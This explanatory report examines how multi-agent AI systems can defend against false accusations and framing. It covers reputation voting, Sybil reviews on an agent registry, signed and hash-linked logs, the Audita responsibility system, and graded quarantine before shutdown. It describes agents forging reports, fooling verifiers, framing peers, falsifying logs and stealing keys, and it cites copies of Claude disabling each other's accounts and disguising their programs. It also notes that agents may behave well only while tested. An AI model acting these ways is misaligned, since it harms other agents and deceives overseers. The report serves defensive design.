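| Fishing, win at any cost | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hint about reports | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
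| Fishing, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Checked, which checks reports, scored higher than Naive in 11 of the 12 settings and about the same in the other, even though its verifier was very small.

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in five settings, compared with four for EscRepVote, but its score of 0.72 with fine-tuned chatbots was the worst in the table and worse than removing agents at random. An owner who knows that attackers will file many false reports might choose Backfire, but EscRepVote is safer for an owner who doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect.

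Small differences in the table probably mean nothing. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote at the default k = 3 with four random seeds instead of eight, its score for fine-tuned marketing agents changed from 2.76 to 3.40. The same test tried values of k from 1 to 7, and 3 did best in six of nine settings, while 1 was never best. But with chatbots told to win by any means, the score went from 4.43 to 3.13 to 6.61 to 3.64 as k increased, which looks like noise.

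Reputations also did not consistently reduce the verifier's work. The verifier used 4 to 37 percent less text under EscRepVote than under Checked in eight settings, but 6 to 71 percent more in the other four. Ignoring known liars reduces the number of checks, but a rule that removes fewer agents leaves more of them to file reports. Backfire needed less verification than Checked in nine settings. It needed 14 percent as much when the fishing agents had orders to misuse reports, but almost twice as much when the marketing agents had the same orders.

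### How Backfire removes honest reporters

Backfire works best against agents that lie constantly, because they get themselves removed. But it also punishes honest agents for mistakes, including the verifier's. Suppose Agent 2 files one true report in each of 15 rounds and the verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of true reports. Agent 2 then has a 54 percent chance of being removed by the end. Persistent lying had the same chance of removing Agent 3 under Checked.

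Agents that report nothing face no such risk, so Backfire removes the honest agents that do the most to find violators. When marketing agents were ordered to win at any cost, Backfire removed about the same share of violators as EscRepVote, but roughly twice the share of innocent agents. EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report, and only gives that agent's input less weight.

The scoring may be slightly unfair to Backfire. It counts an agent as guilty only if the judging model flagged it for breaking a norm, and none of the marketing norms mentions false reports. Removing an agent that filed false reports but advertised honestly therefore counted as a mistake.

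Penalties for false reports also create a new way to frame an agent. Agent 8 could move some boxes at night, with the owner's permission, in a way that looks like theft. Agent 5, the auditor, reports it, the verifier finds the permission, and Backfire removes Agent 5. Agent 8 has then got rid of the auditor without accusing anyone. Under EscRepVote, Agent 8 would have to do this repeatedly, until nobody listened to the auditor. A verifier could reduce the danger by penalising only reports that it considers dishonest, but it would then have to judge what the reporter knew as well as what the accused did.

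### What the simulations left out

The reputation formulas depend on whether the verifier accepts a report, not on whether the report is true. If Agent 8 finds a kind of forgery that the verifier accepts, each successful lie counts as a confirmed report and raises Agent 8's reputation. An honest agent loses reputation whenever the verifier wrongly rejects its report. An attacker that could reliably fool the verifier would therefore become the most trusted reporter in the system.

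Ye and Steinhardt say that a sophisticated attacker could target the verifier directly, and that their tests do not cover this. The bad agents wrote their own reasons for each report, and some of those reasons may have misled the verifier. But the agents did not see its verdicts, so they could not learn which reasons it accepted.

The proofs about laundering are also narrower than the simulations. They apply to one agent that lies at a steady rate, with a verifier that never errs. They do not cover agents that adapt to their current reputation or take turns lying.

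Each simulation also had a fixed group of agents with one identity each, so none could escape a bad reputation by registering again. Under EscRepVote, an agent with one rejected report needs six confirmed ones to get back to 2/3, but a new identity starts at 2/3 and can trigger a check immediately. If registering is easier than finding six real offences, a liar will register again. The owner could start newcomers at 1/3, so that two of them have to agree before the verifier checks. An attacker would then register two identities at a time, and an honest newcomer that saw something alone would have to wait for another agent to support its report.

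### Fake reviewers in a live system

A public registry of AI agents shows what can happen to reputations when identities are easy to create. ERC-8004, launched on January 29, 2026, is a standard for recording agents and reviews of them on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all the registry's activity on three blockchains up to May 13, about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 pieces of feedback.

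Any account except the agent's registered owner or operator can review an agent. Reviewers do not have to prove they have used the agent, and an owner can get around that restriction by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, and flagged them as likely Sybil identities.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
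|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback flagged as Sybil | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged feedback on an agent's score | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

The flagged feedback inflated scores on Ethereum, lowered them on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference to the typical agent on Base, although the average effect on Base was larger, at −5.2 points. These results cover only agents that also had unflagged feedback for comparison. On BNB Smart Chain, that was 154 of 4,310 rated agents.

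The lower scores on BNB Smart Chain are not good evidence of framing. Most feedback there fell between 70 and 80, and many reviewers gave similar scores to one agent after another under the same labels. Xiong and colleagues think this looks like automated accounts filling the registry with reviews. A program that gives everyone about 75 would lower the score of an agent that others had rated 90, even if nobody wanted to harm it. Shared funding also doesn't prove that accounts have the same owner, since a company might pay to set up accounts for many customers.

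Deliberate attacks would nevertheless be cheap. The median cost of posting one piece of feedback was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The registry's own summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

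Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack. But agents on Base had only about four reviews each, and a single zero would still lower the average of an agent with four reviews from 95 to 76. Xiong and colleagues also recommend using the median instead of the average, limiting how much each reviewer can contribute, and requiring a deposit that a reviewer loses if somebody successfully disputes the review. The median alone would not help much on Base, because more than nine in ten reviews there came from flagged accounts, so those reviews would usually determine the median too.

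Two of their other proposals deal with fake identities more directly. One limits the combined influence of accounts that share a source of money, so that opening a hundred accounts gives an attacker no more weight than opening one. An attacker could get around this by funding each account separately, though that takes more effort. The other requires each review to point to a real payment or completed task. On each of the three blockchains, at most 0.6 percent of the feedback included proof of payment. Under such a rule, a competitor could still buy an agent's cheapest service and leave a dishonest review, but it would have to pay the agent it was trying to harm.

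## Can evidence be made impossible to forge?

Cryptography can stop Agent 8 from writing a message in Agent 3's name or editing an old log undetected, but it can't show that a message is true or that a log is complete. Agent 8 can also frame Agent 3 without forging anything, by arranging events so that Agent 3 really becomes a cause of an accident. To protect Agent 3 from that, the owner also needs a rule about what counts as guilt.

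### What signatures and sealed logs prove

An agent that signs its messages keeps a private key secret and shares a public key with everyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If Agent 8 changes one character of a message that Agent 3 signed, the check fails.

In a hash-linked log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. If somebody alters the tenth entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the eleventh.

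However, somebody who controls the whole log can alter an entry and then recompute every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's permissions and audit log off the machine it runs on, therefore lets operators store the latest hash outside the system. A rewritten log won't match the stored hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that if an organisation keeps its logs entirely on its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

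A Merkle commitment seals many messages at once. A program hashes every message from, say, the past hour, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains, and the owner publishes it. If the hour had 1,000 messages, about ten further hashes are enough to prove that a particular message was among them.

| Tool | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Which key signed a message, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the message is true |
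| Hash-linked log | The order of the entries, and that nobody has changed or removed one since an outsider copied the latest hash | Whether the log left something out from the start |
| Merkle commitment | Which messages the log contained when the owner published the root | Whether the log left something out before then |

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested logs that were false from the start. They made a coding agent's harness (the software that runs an agent and writes its log) falsify entries in a hash-linked log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 logs passed the hash check.

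More cryptography would not have helped. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that if an agent can leave a violation out of its own log without changing anybody else's records, no signature or hash on that log can establish that the agent broke no rules, though one authenticated violation can be enough to prove that it did. Agent 3 will therefore find it much harder to prove that it has never broken a rule than to answer one specific charge.

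### Witnesses who replay the log

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which computers that don't trust each other can respond to specific accusations. Each computer, or node, keeps a hash-linked log of every message it sends and receives. A node sends each message with a signed copy of its log's latest hash, and the recipient returns a signed acknowledgement with its own latest hash. Each node then has proof that the other logged the exchange.

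Each node has several other nodes as witnesses, which collect its signed hashes and ask for the log behind them. If the node has been showing different logs to different partners, the hashes won't fit into a single chain. The witnesses then feed the logged inputs to a clean copy of the program the node should be running, called the reference program. If the copy's outputs differ from the logged ones, the witnesses have proof of a fault, which any other node can check by repeating the replay. If a node merely fails to answer, the others suspect it until it responds.

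Haeberlen and colleagues proved that in PeerReview, no correct node will ever have valid proof of a fault against another correct node. PeerReview is therefore non-frameable, meaning no coalition can produce accepted proof of guilt against an agent that followed the rules. This holds even if all of a node's witnesses are dishonest, because they would have to forge an innocent node's signature to convict it, whereas in a vote, enough colluders can convict anybody. Dishonest witnesses can still protect a guilty node by keeping quiet.

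In a simulated run of a shared email service, the researchers also made three nodes falsely claim that a stored item did not exist, and PeerReview exposed the nodes after their first wrong answer. With five witnesses for each node, average network traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. The main experiments used 1024-bit RSA keys, which are too short to be safe today, but a new version could use a stronger signature scheme.

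PeerReview can't tell whether a node's inputs are true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. PeerReview also checks only that a node behaves as the reference program would, so a node can do anything that program would do, however harmful.

PeerReview assumes that a correct program always gives the same output for the same input, and that a reference program defines correct behaviour. Neither assumption holds for language-model agents. A language model may word its answer differently on a second run, and PeerReview would treat the difference as proof of a fault even if the agent was innocent. No reference program exists for a task like planning good routes. The owner could replay Agent 8's log with a fresh copy of the same model, but if that model is misaligned, the copy will misbehave in the same way and Agent 8 will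 pass.

### How Audita assigns responsibility

In *Audita* (2026), Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen of Duke University describe their system for judging agents by written duties instead of a reference program. Every message includes its author, its content, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, the effect it should have, and a signature over all of these. Listing an earlier message is called citing it. If Agent 3 cites Agent 2's stock count when it sends a robot to shelf 12, it is stating that it sent the robot because of that count.

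A recorder stores the messages with signed delivery receipts and regularly seals them under a Merkle root. When something goes wrong, Audita sorts the messages into three groups. Messages that pass every check are certified, and only these can count against an agent. Messages that fail any check are suspect, and messages that a receipt, citation or seal refers to but nobody can find are missing.

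The owner defines in advance what counts as an adverse outcome, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita follows the citations back from the outcome and discards commands that never took effect. It then looks for the smallest sets of messages without which the outcome would not have happened. An agent's failure to send a required message, such as an order to halt, can also be a cause.

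An agent's degree of responsibility for the outcome is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of messages or omissions in such a set, and |W| is the number of other facts that Audita has to hold fixed at what really happened for the change to make a difference. In all of Du and Chen's scenarios |W| is zero. If an agent belongs to several such sets, Audita uses the highest result.

Suppose Agent 3 sends an order that makes a robot hit a shelf, and the robot would not have hit it otherwise. Agent 3's degree is 1. If Agents 3 and 8 both send such orders and either one is enough to cause the collision, Audita has to cancel both to prevent it, so each agent's degree is 1/2. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame.

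Before reporting a cause, Audita replays the incident without it and checks that the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin. The replay can confirm that a message made a difference, but not that its author did anything wrong. Audita finds an agent culpable only if it was a cause and breached a duty that the owner had registered. If an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome, Audita reports the breach but does not hold the agent responsible for the accident.

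### Framing without forgery

An insider can make an innocent agent a true cause of harm. Suppose Agent 8 secretly decides that it will order a robot to drive dangerously fast only if Agent 3 publishes a route plan, and that it will cite the plan as its reason. Agent 3 publishes an ordinary plan, Agent 8 gives the order, and the robot hits a worker.

Every signature is valid and the log is complete. When Audita replays the incident without Agent 3's plan, Agent 8 acts properly and nobody gets hurt, so Agent 3 correctly gets a degree of 1. A system that shut down whichever agent the accident depended on would shut down Agent 3.

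Du and Chen describe a second attack in which the framer does not cause the accident. Suppose Agent 9 sends a robot down an aisle too fast while Agent 3 properly routes another robot across it. If Agent 8, the framer, put a third robot in the aisle as it normally would, there would be a collision whatever Agent 3 did. Instead, Agent 8 holds its robot back, so the collision that occurs depends on Agent 3's route, and Agent 3's degree rises from 0 to 1.

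No log can prevent these attacks, because the log is already accurate. Audita reports Agent 3 as involved but not culpable, because it broke no duty. Whichever agent ordered the dangerous speed was a cause and did break a duty.

### What the five theorems guarantee

Under Theorem 1, Audita never finds an agent culpable if its certified conduct complied with its duties, whatever other agents do, sign or delete. The proof requires duties that a program can check using only the agent's messages, its omissions and the messages it received. Another agent's opinion of Agent 3 therefore can't count as evidence of what Agent 3 did. Du and Chen acknowledge that the theorem follows from how they built the verdict, but the guarantee is still useful because an owner can know exactly what a verifier has to ignore.

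Theorem 2 requires the owner to first declare how each agent would normally behave, for example by naming the vendor's own version of the agent with clean instructions. If colluders depart from this standard and so raise an innocent agent's involvement, Audita can produce a certificate that identifies the departures responsible and gives each framer a degree of responsibility. Anyone can check the certificate by replay. The declared standard brings back something like PeerReview's reference program, and a different standard may produce a different certificate.

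Theorem 3 covers destroyed evidence. If somebody deletes messages that showed Agent 8's responsibility, Audita flags the gap and identifies who wrote the missing messages. It then reports a range of possible degrees of responsibility instead of one number, and the top of the range is never lower than the degree the full record had established. Agent 8 can therefore make its guilt uncertain by deleting messages, but it can't make itself look innocent. The range also protects Agent 3. If Agents 3 and 8 were equally responsible and somebody deleted Agent 8's order, Agent 3's range would be from 1/2 to 1, with the lower end no higher than its degree under the full record.

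According to Theorem 4, no auditor that relies only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and convict every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. Agent 3 might follow every rule, make an honest mistake and cause a collision. The auditor would then have to both clear and convict it. To catch every harmful wrong answer, the auditor would also need to know the right answers to the agents' tasks. This limits how far an owner can rely on guilt when deciding on a shutdown, because an agent that keeps making honest mistakes may be too dangerous to leave running.

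Under Theorem 5, attackers can't use the certificates to frame another agent. Suppose Agent 8 causes a near miss, Agent 5 rightly halts Agent 3's robot in response, and the delay puts that robot in a worker's path. Agent 5's halt helped make Agent 3 a cause of the danger, so under a naive certificate Agent 5 would be culpable for framing Agent 3. Audita finds an agent culpable of framing only if the act that framed the other agent also broke a duty. The theorem extends this to accusations about accusations, through any number of layers. But if Agent 8 frames another agent by holding back its robot and breaks no duty in doing so, Audita can name Agent 8 in a certificate but can't find it culpable.

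### How well Audita worked in tests

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a group of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. One agent planned, three solved the problem, one combined their answers and one checked the result. The researchers measured each method's error as the distance between the degrees of responsibility it assigned and the true ones. An AI judge had an error of 0.589, and Audita had an error of 0.159 without seeing the correct answers to the problems.

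Part of this gap comes from how Du and Chen defined responsibility. They counted an agent as responsible only if it had breached a duty, and in 138 of 145 failures the responsible agents included both a solver and the agent that combined the answers. A judge that has to name one culprit will do badly on that measure. Without its duty rules, Audita's error rose to 0.408. A method that divides credit by averaging each agent's contribution over many combinations of agents had an error of 0.223, lower than the judge's, and beat Audita when the agents ran on the smallest model.

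Replay also matters for Audita's accuracy. Audita could not replay the failed runs in Who&When, and on those runs a reduced version named the right agent 40.8 percent of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 percent for judges using the same model.

The tests of false accusations used a simulated facility with several robots. In 300 accidents that no agent had caused, Audita blamed nobody, while AI judges named a culprit every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". Arslan's auditors accused nobody when the agents raised no alarm. The judges may have done worse than these auditors partly because an accident had happened. They also ran on Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024.

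Du and Chen then attacked the records. When they removed the signatures and seals and inserted forged messages, Audita's method blamed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts, and its error rose as high as 0.365. The same forgeries had no effect when the signatures and seals were in place. In 450 tests with deleted messages, Audita flagged every deletion, and the range it gave always included the true degree.

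They also ran the two insider attacks in 600 incidents. The innocent agent's involvement reached 1 every time, but Audita never found that agent culpable and always produced a certificate naming the attacker. In 330 attempts to get a harmless third agent convicted of the framing, Audita named the real attacker each time. These attacks came from the theorems, so the results show that the software behaves as proved, but not how it would fare against an attacker who looks for something the proofs don't cover.

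The time Audita takes roughly doubles with each additional message that might have caused the incident. It took 0.92 seconds with eight such messages and 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 20 would take about an hour.

### Can an owner replay an agent exactly?

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, and exact replay is the hardest for most owners to meet. AI services process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which sometimes changes the next word the model writes. *DiFR* (2025) explains that exact checks are possible when the model, software and hardware are all fixed, but real deployments often mix several kinds of each.

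Special software can remove most of this variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. Three of the four setups gave identical results in every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but none did with Gemma 3 4B. The researchers' own program, also called Vosti, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically that it should, under stated assumptions. It was faster than vLLM's repeatable mode on long outputs but slower than both programs' ordinary modes.

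*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the overhead of exact reproducibility fell from about 61.5 percent in an early version to 34 percent in a later one. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes adding this overhead only to requests that need exact results. But an owner who wants to be able to investigate any accident doesn't know beforehand which requests those will be.

A customer who rents a closed model can't hold its software or hardware constant between replays. In that case, Audita replays an incident many times with and without the suspected cause and compares how often the outcome occurs. With 100 replays of each version and a 5 percent risk of error, its formula confirms the cause only if removing it lowers the outcome's observed frequency by about 30 percentage points more than the set margin. With 1,000 replays of each, the drop must exceed the margin by about 9 points. Audita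 would therefore miss many real causes, including some that might show who framed Agent 3.

Theorem 1 depends less on replay than the other theorems do, because a breach finding needs only the messages. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a guarantee for AI agents that works without replay. Under this guarantee, neither the agent nor its operator can later deny or change what the system logged at the time.

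### Does the record contain everything?

The second assumption is that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. Deployed systems fall far short of this. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records can also be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with the software. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, failed to record some of its model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the logs showed that anything was missing.

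Their solution is a second record that the agent's software can't change. A separate program logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the processes the agent started and the files it changed. The researchers compared the two records using rules they had fixed beforehand. They found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The best AI reader given only the agent's own log caught about half of the alterations while flagging few honest logs.

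In the warehouse, the robots' controllers could keep the second record. If Agent 8 falsely logged that Agent 3 had sent a robot to the wrong address, the entry would not match the controller's log. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every kind of important action. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. However, Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

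A complete message log would also help when Agent 8 frames Agent 3 by withholding stock figures. If Agent 8 has a registered duty to answer requests for these figures, its signed receipts show that it received the requests, and Audita can treat its failure to answer as a breach. But the owner has to think of this duty in advance.

Agents can still affect each other outside any message system, for example by leaving a pallet in a robot's path. In the Hugging Face incident, agents used an improvised message board. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the agents' coordination off the record, Audita missed responsibility worth 0.157 on its scale, but it never assigned any agent too much in 1,200 runs. That is less reassuring for Agent 3 if the evidence that would clear it is also off the record. If Agent 8 secretly gave Agent 3 a false safety warning, the log would contain Agent 3's strange reaction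 but not the warning.

### Who holds the keys?

The third assumption is that nobody steals an agent's private key. If Agent 8 copies Agent 3's key, it can sign a dangerous order as Agent 3, and the order will pass every check. Audita will then wrongly find that Agent 3 broke a duty, and the owner will trust that verdict more than one based on an ordinary log. Key theft is a realistic danger when agents share machines or have administrator access. In Anthropic's turf-war experiment, copies of Claude disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own programs.

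The owner also needs a trustworthy list of which key belongs to which agent. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies SAGA, a system in which a central service registers agents and their owners and controls which agents may contact each other. The paper shows that an attacker who took over parts of this service could register users without checking who they were, making it easy to create Sybil identities. The attacker could also discard an owner's request to revoke a harmful agent.

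Laws and colleagues built a version of the service that keeps working correctly as long as enough of its machines have not been compromised, but it handled the most common requests at only about 1 percent of the original's rate. Watching the service for signs of tampering preserved about 95 percent of the original speed, and having agents send it test requests preserved about 85 percent. These faster methods detect an attack only after it has begun, so they suit a reversible quarantine better than a permanent shutdown.

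### Vague duties and manipulated agents

Even if all three assumptions hold, the verdict still depends on how the duties are written. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the standard for a breach, the finding of guilt changed in 69.8 percent of cases. Whoever writes the duties has a lot of power over which agents get convicted. If Agent 8's owner helps write them, the owner could add a duty that Agent 3 can hardly avoid breaching.

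A program can check from the record whether an agent obeyed a narrow duty such as "never order a speed above two metres per second". If an owner registers a broad duty such as "act responsibly", a person or an AI judge has to interpret it, and Agent 8 can try to mislead them. Narrow duties avoid this problem but leave gaps, so an agent that knows the rules can do harm without breaking any.

Zhao suggests deciding in advance which records would prove a breach, and accepting that some cases can't be decided. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a company requires a person to approve certain emails, but it has lost the approval log for the hour when an agent sent one. Zhao classes the case as undecidable because someone may have approved the email. An owner who treated every missing approval as a breach would give Agent 8 a reason to destroy the records of Agent 3's approvals.

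Audita gives the least protection to an agent that somebody manipulates into a real breach of duty. Theorem 1 protects only agents that follow their duties, and language models don't do so reliably. Mao and colleagues found that false blame led agents to damage correct work. Suppose Agent 3 has a duty never to delete an order without the owner's approval. If Agent 8 convinces Agent 3 that an order is fraudulent and Agent 3 deletes it, Agent 3's own signed message proves the breach. Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee a certificate against Agent 8, because it applies only when the framed agent followed the rules.

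The owner could rewrite the duty to let Agent 3 delete an order when another agent reports fraud. Agent 3 would then be innocent, but Agent 8 could get any order deleted by falsely reporting fraud. A duty to report truthfully would make Agent 8 culpable, but only if the record shows that the order was genuine.

If Agent 3 cites Agent 8's message when it deletes the order, the record at least preserves the manipulation, and an investigator can follow the citation to find out why Agent 3 broke its duty. A system that automatically shuts down every culpable agent would remove Agent 3 and might leave Agent 8 running.

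## What should happen between an accusation and a permanent shutdown?

The owner should first respond to an accusation with the mildest restriction that keeps the accused agent from doing harm, and tighten it only as the evidence gets stronger. If the warehouse owner answers Agent 8's false report with an hour's quarantine, Agent 3 loses an hour of work, whereas the same report would destroy Agent 3 if the owner's only response were deletion.

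### Five steps from watching to deletion

| Step | Harm it prevents | Cost if the agent is innocent | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | None directly, but the owner notices harm sooner | Time spent checking | Yes |
| Loss of one permission | Harm that needs this permission, such as sending goods off site | The tasks that need it | Yes, apart from missed work |
| Quarantine | Most new harm, if the isolation holds | All its work for as long as it lasts | Yes, apart from missed work |
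| Suspension with state saved | Anything the agent could do while running | Its work until somebody restarts it, and knowledge that goes out of date | Mostly |
| Deletion | A later restart, or theft of the saved copy | Everything the agent had learned | No |

A quarantined agent still runs and can answer questions, but it can't reach the robots or the agents it works with. A suspended agent doesn't run, and the owner keeps a copy of its memory and settings.

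Once the owner has suspended an agent, deleting it adds little protection and destroys its memory. Agent 3's memory may hold the message that Agent 8 used to mislead it, so an attacker who has framed Agent 3 will want it deleted quickly.

Agent 8 may take Agent 3's orders while Agent 3 is restricted, so switching Agent 3 back on doesn't fully undo the restriction. The owner can remove much of Agent 8's gain by giving the orders to a backup planner instead, or by making up Agent 3's share afterwards. An agent that the verifier clears should get its old access back at once, rather than having to earn it back as it would in the AWS design.

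### Cheap first steps and sensitive detectors

More severe restrictions cost more when imposed wrongly, so each level of restriction needs its own threshold for the probability of a fault. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 agents are faulty, and a sensitive detector flags 99 of those and 999 healthy ones. A faulty agent left running does $100,000 of damage. Permanently losing a healthy agent costs $20,000, mostly because of what it had learned, and quarantining one for an hour costs $500.

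The owner could shut down every flagged agent, or switch to a stricter detector that catches only 70 percent of faulty agents but wrongly flags just one healthy agent in 10,000. The owner could also keep the sensitive detector, quarantine whatever it flags, and use the hour for a second check that catches 95 percent of the faulty agents and wrongly identifies 1 percent of the healthy ones as faulty.

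| Policy | Healthy agents lost | Faulty agents left running | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down every flagged agent | 999 | 1 | $20.1 million |
| Use the stricter detector | 10 | 30 | $3.2 million |
| Quarantine, then check again | 10 | 6 | $1.3 million |

The third total includes about $500,000 for 999 unnecessary quarantines. The owner gets far more false alarms than with the stricter detector, but the total cost is still lower because most of those false alarms cost only $500 each.

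After the second check, about 90 percent of the condemned agents really are faulty. That is plenty to justify suspending them but arguably too little to justify deleting them. Suppose keeping a faulty agent suspended carries $1,000 of expected damage because somebody might restart it by mistake. Deleting an agent is then better than keeping it suspended only if the probability that it is faulty is above 20,000/21,000, or about 95 percent.

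All of this assumes that the second check can catch the first one's mistakes. If Agent 8's forged log fools both checks, the quarantine only delays the wrongful shutdown by an hour. The owner should use that hour to collect evidence that Agent 8 can't influence. For example, the owner could give Agent 3 complete stock figures and a batch of old orders. If Agent 3 plans sensibly once it has all the information, the trouble probably came from outside the agent. The test is less informative about a capable misaligned agent, which may recognise the test and behave well until its release.

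### What server clusters do when they lose contact

Engineers have let machines shut each other down for decades. In a cluster, several servers share a job so that one can take over if another fails. Suppose Servers A and B can both write to a disk that stores order records, but only one is allowed to write at a time. They send each other regular signals, and B stops hearing from A. A may have crashed, or the cable between them may have failed. If B takes over while A is still writing, the two servers can corrupt the records.

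B therefore uses a remote-controlled switch to cut A's power, and takes over only after the switch confirms that A is off. This procedure, called fencing, stops A from writing whether or not A is faulty. The warehouse owner has a similar reason to confirm that Agent 3 has stopped before another planner starts steering the same robots.

If both servers are healthy and only the cable is broken, each server treats the other as failed and signals the switch to turn it off. In this "fence race", both signals may get through, which takes down the whole service although neither server had a fault. If only one gets through, the server that was turned off may restart, still receive nothing from the other, and have it turned off in turn. This can repeat until somebody repairs the cable.

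A quorum rule prevents servers that lose contact from fencing (forcibly isolating) each other. Servers may fence another only if they belong to a group with more than half of the votes. In a cluster of three, a server that has lost contact with the other two has one vote and must stand down, while the other two may fence it. In a cluster of two, neither server has a majority after they lose contact, so engineers often add a small third machine that votes for one side.

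Engineers can also add a delay. For example, if the switch waits ten seconds before cutting A's power but cuts B's immediately, A stays on when both servers order each other's shutdown at the same time. Pacemaker, a widely used program for managing clusters, can use such a delay to protect whichever server runs the more important services. To keep the server that lost power from shutting down the other when it restarts, engineers can make it wait until it detects the other server before it does anything.

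Anthropic's turf wars between copies of Claude were much like fence races, in which computers in a cluster race to shut each other down. A quorum rule would have stopped any copy from acting alone. In the warehouse, a delay before shutdown could protect Agent 5, the only auditor. When two agents accuse each other, the verifier could treat the reports as one dispute, so that neither agent gains by filing first.

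These rules were designed to handle broken cables, though, rather than lies. Colluders who fall short of a quorum can still mislead honest agents into voting with them. A fixed delay also makes the favoured agent an obvious target for takeover, because it wins every dispute. A wrongly fenced server usually loses only a few minutes, because its records are safe on the shared disk, so engineers can accept wrongful fencing. A system that acts as quickly but deletes the losing agent lacks the recovery that makes such mistakes tolerable. Some clusters leave the suspected server running and only block its access to the disk, much like taking away one of an agent's permissions.

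### Repairing agents instead of removing them

Experiments with language-model agents give some support for responses milder than removal. Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-Guard, the defence that replaces attackers but cleans up the replies of agents they have deceived, alongside two versions of an earlier defence, AgentXposed. One version tries to redirect a suspected agent's reasoning, and the other ejects the agent. The researchers used five sets of attacks on groups built from each of two models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B, for a total of ten comparisons.

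Redirecting the agents that AgentXposed suspected left fewer misbehaving agents after three rounds in six of the ten comparisons, and ejecting them left fewer in the other four. The two never differed by more than 9 percentage points. Ejection therefore added little safety over redirection here, although neither version was much of a defence. On mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini, 18 percent of agents misbehaved with no defence, 27 percent with redirection and 36 percent with ejection. Perhaps AgentXposed ejected healthy agents whose correct answers would have helped the rest, but the results don't show which agents it ejected.

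INFA-Guard itself did much better. With Qwen3-235B, it cut the share of misbehaving agents from 79 to 13 percent when attackers argued for wrong answers to common-sense questions. Some of that success must come from better detection, so the result doesn't show how much repairing agents helps compared with removing them. AcMAS also lets suspects keep working, and it did better than isolating them.

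INFA-Guard reserves milder treatment for agents that it classes as deceived. If it classes an agent as an attacker, it replaces it with a copy of the agent it rates least suspicious, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. This works in experiments where every agent answers the same question. But in the warehouse, a wrongly condemned Agent 3 could become a second Agent 2, leaving the owner with two stock counters and one fewer route planner. An owner using this method should at least save a copy of Agent 3 first.

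### Who confirms a shutdown, and who can object?

A person can't approve every restriction in time. If Agent 3 sends ten orders a second and the night clerk needs five minutes to read a report, it sends 3,000 more orders before the clerk can decide. It makes more sense for software to quarantine an agent at once and for a person to decide on anything permanent. In the example with 100,000 agents, this leaves the clerk with 104 cases instead of 1,098.

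The clerk may still stop paying attention. When nine in ten of the cases she reviews are genuine, confirming all of them will feel reasonable, and she will confirm a well-made forgery too. The owner could test her by mixing in a few cases where the agent is known to be innocent. She should also see the original records before the accuser's conclusion, since seeing such a conclusion badly misled Arslan's auditors.

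The accused agent's operator, the person or company that runs it, should also get notice. The operator may know something that isn't in any log, such as that Agent 3 received a new tool that morning. Asking only the agent is risky, because many of the models that Mao and colleagues tested confessed to faults they had not caused. A useful notice would state what the agent allegedly did and when, which records support this, and which restrictions now apply. It should go through a channel the agent can't read, because a guilty agent could use the details to hide what it did.

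Notice of an accusation can be given only if there is someone to notify. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that today's technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering every agent to an identified legal person and checking its actions against machine-readable legal rules while it runs. They expect courts to be too slow to deal with agents, because legal processes work after the fact and are cut off from the systems where the conduct took place.

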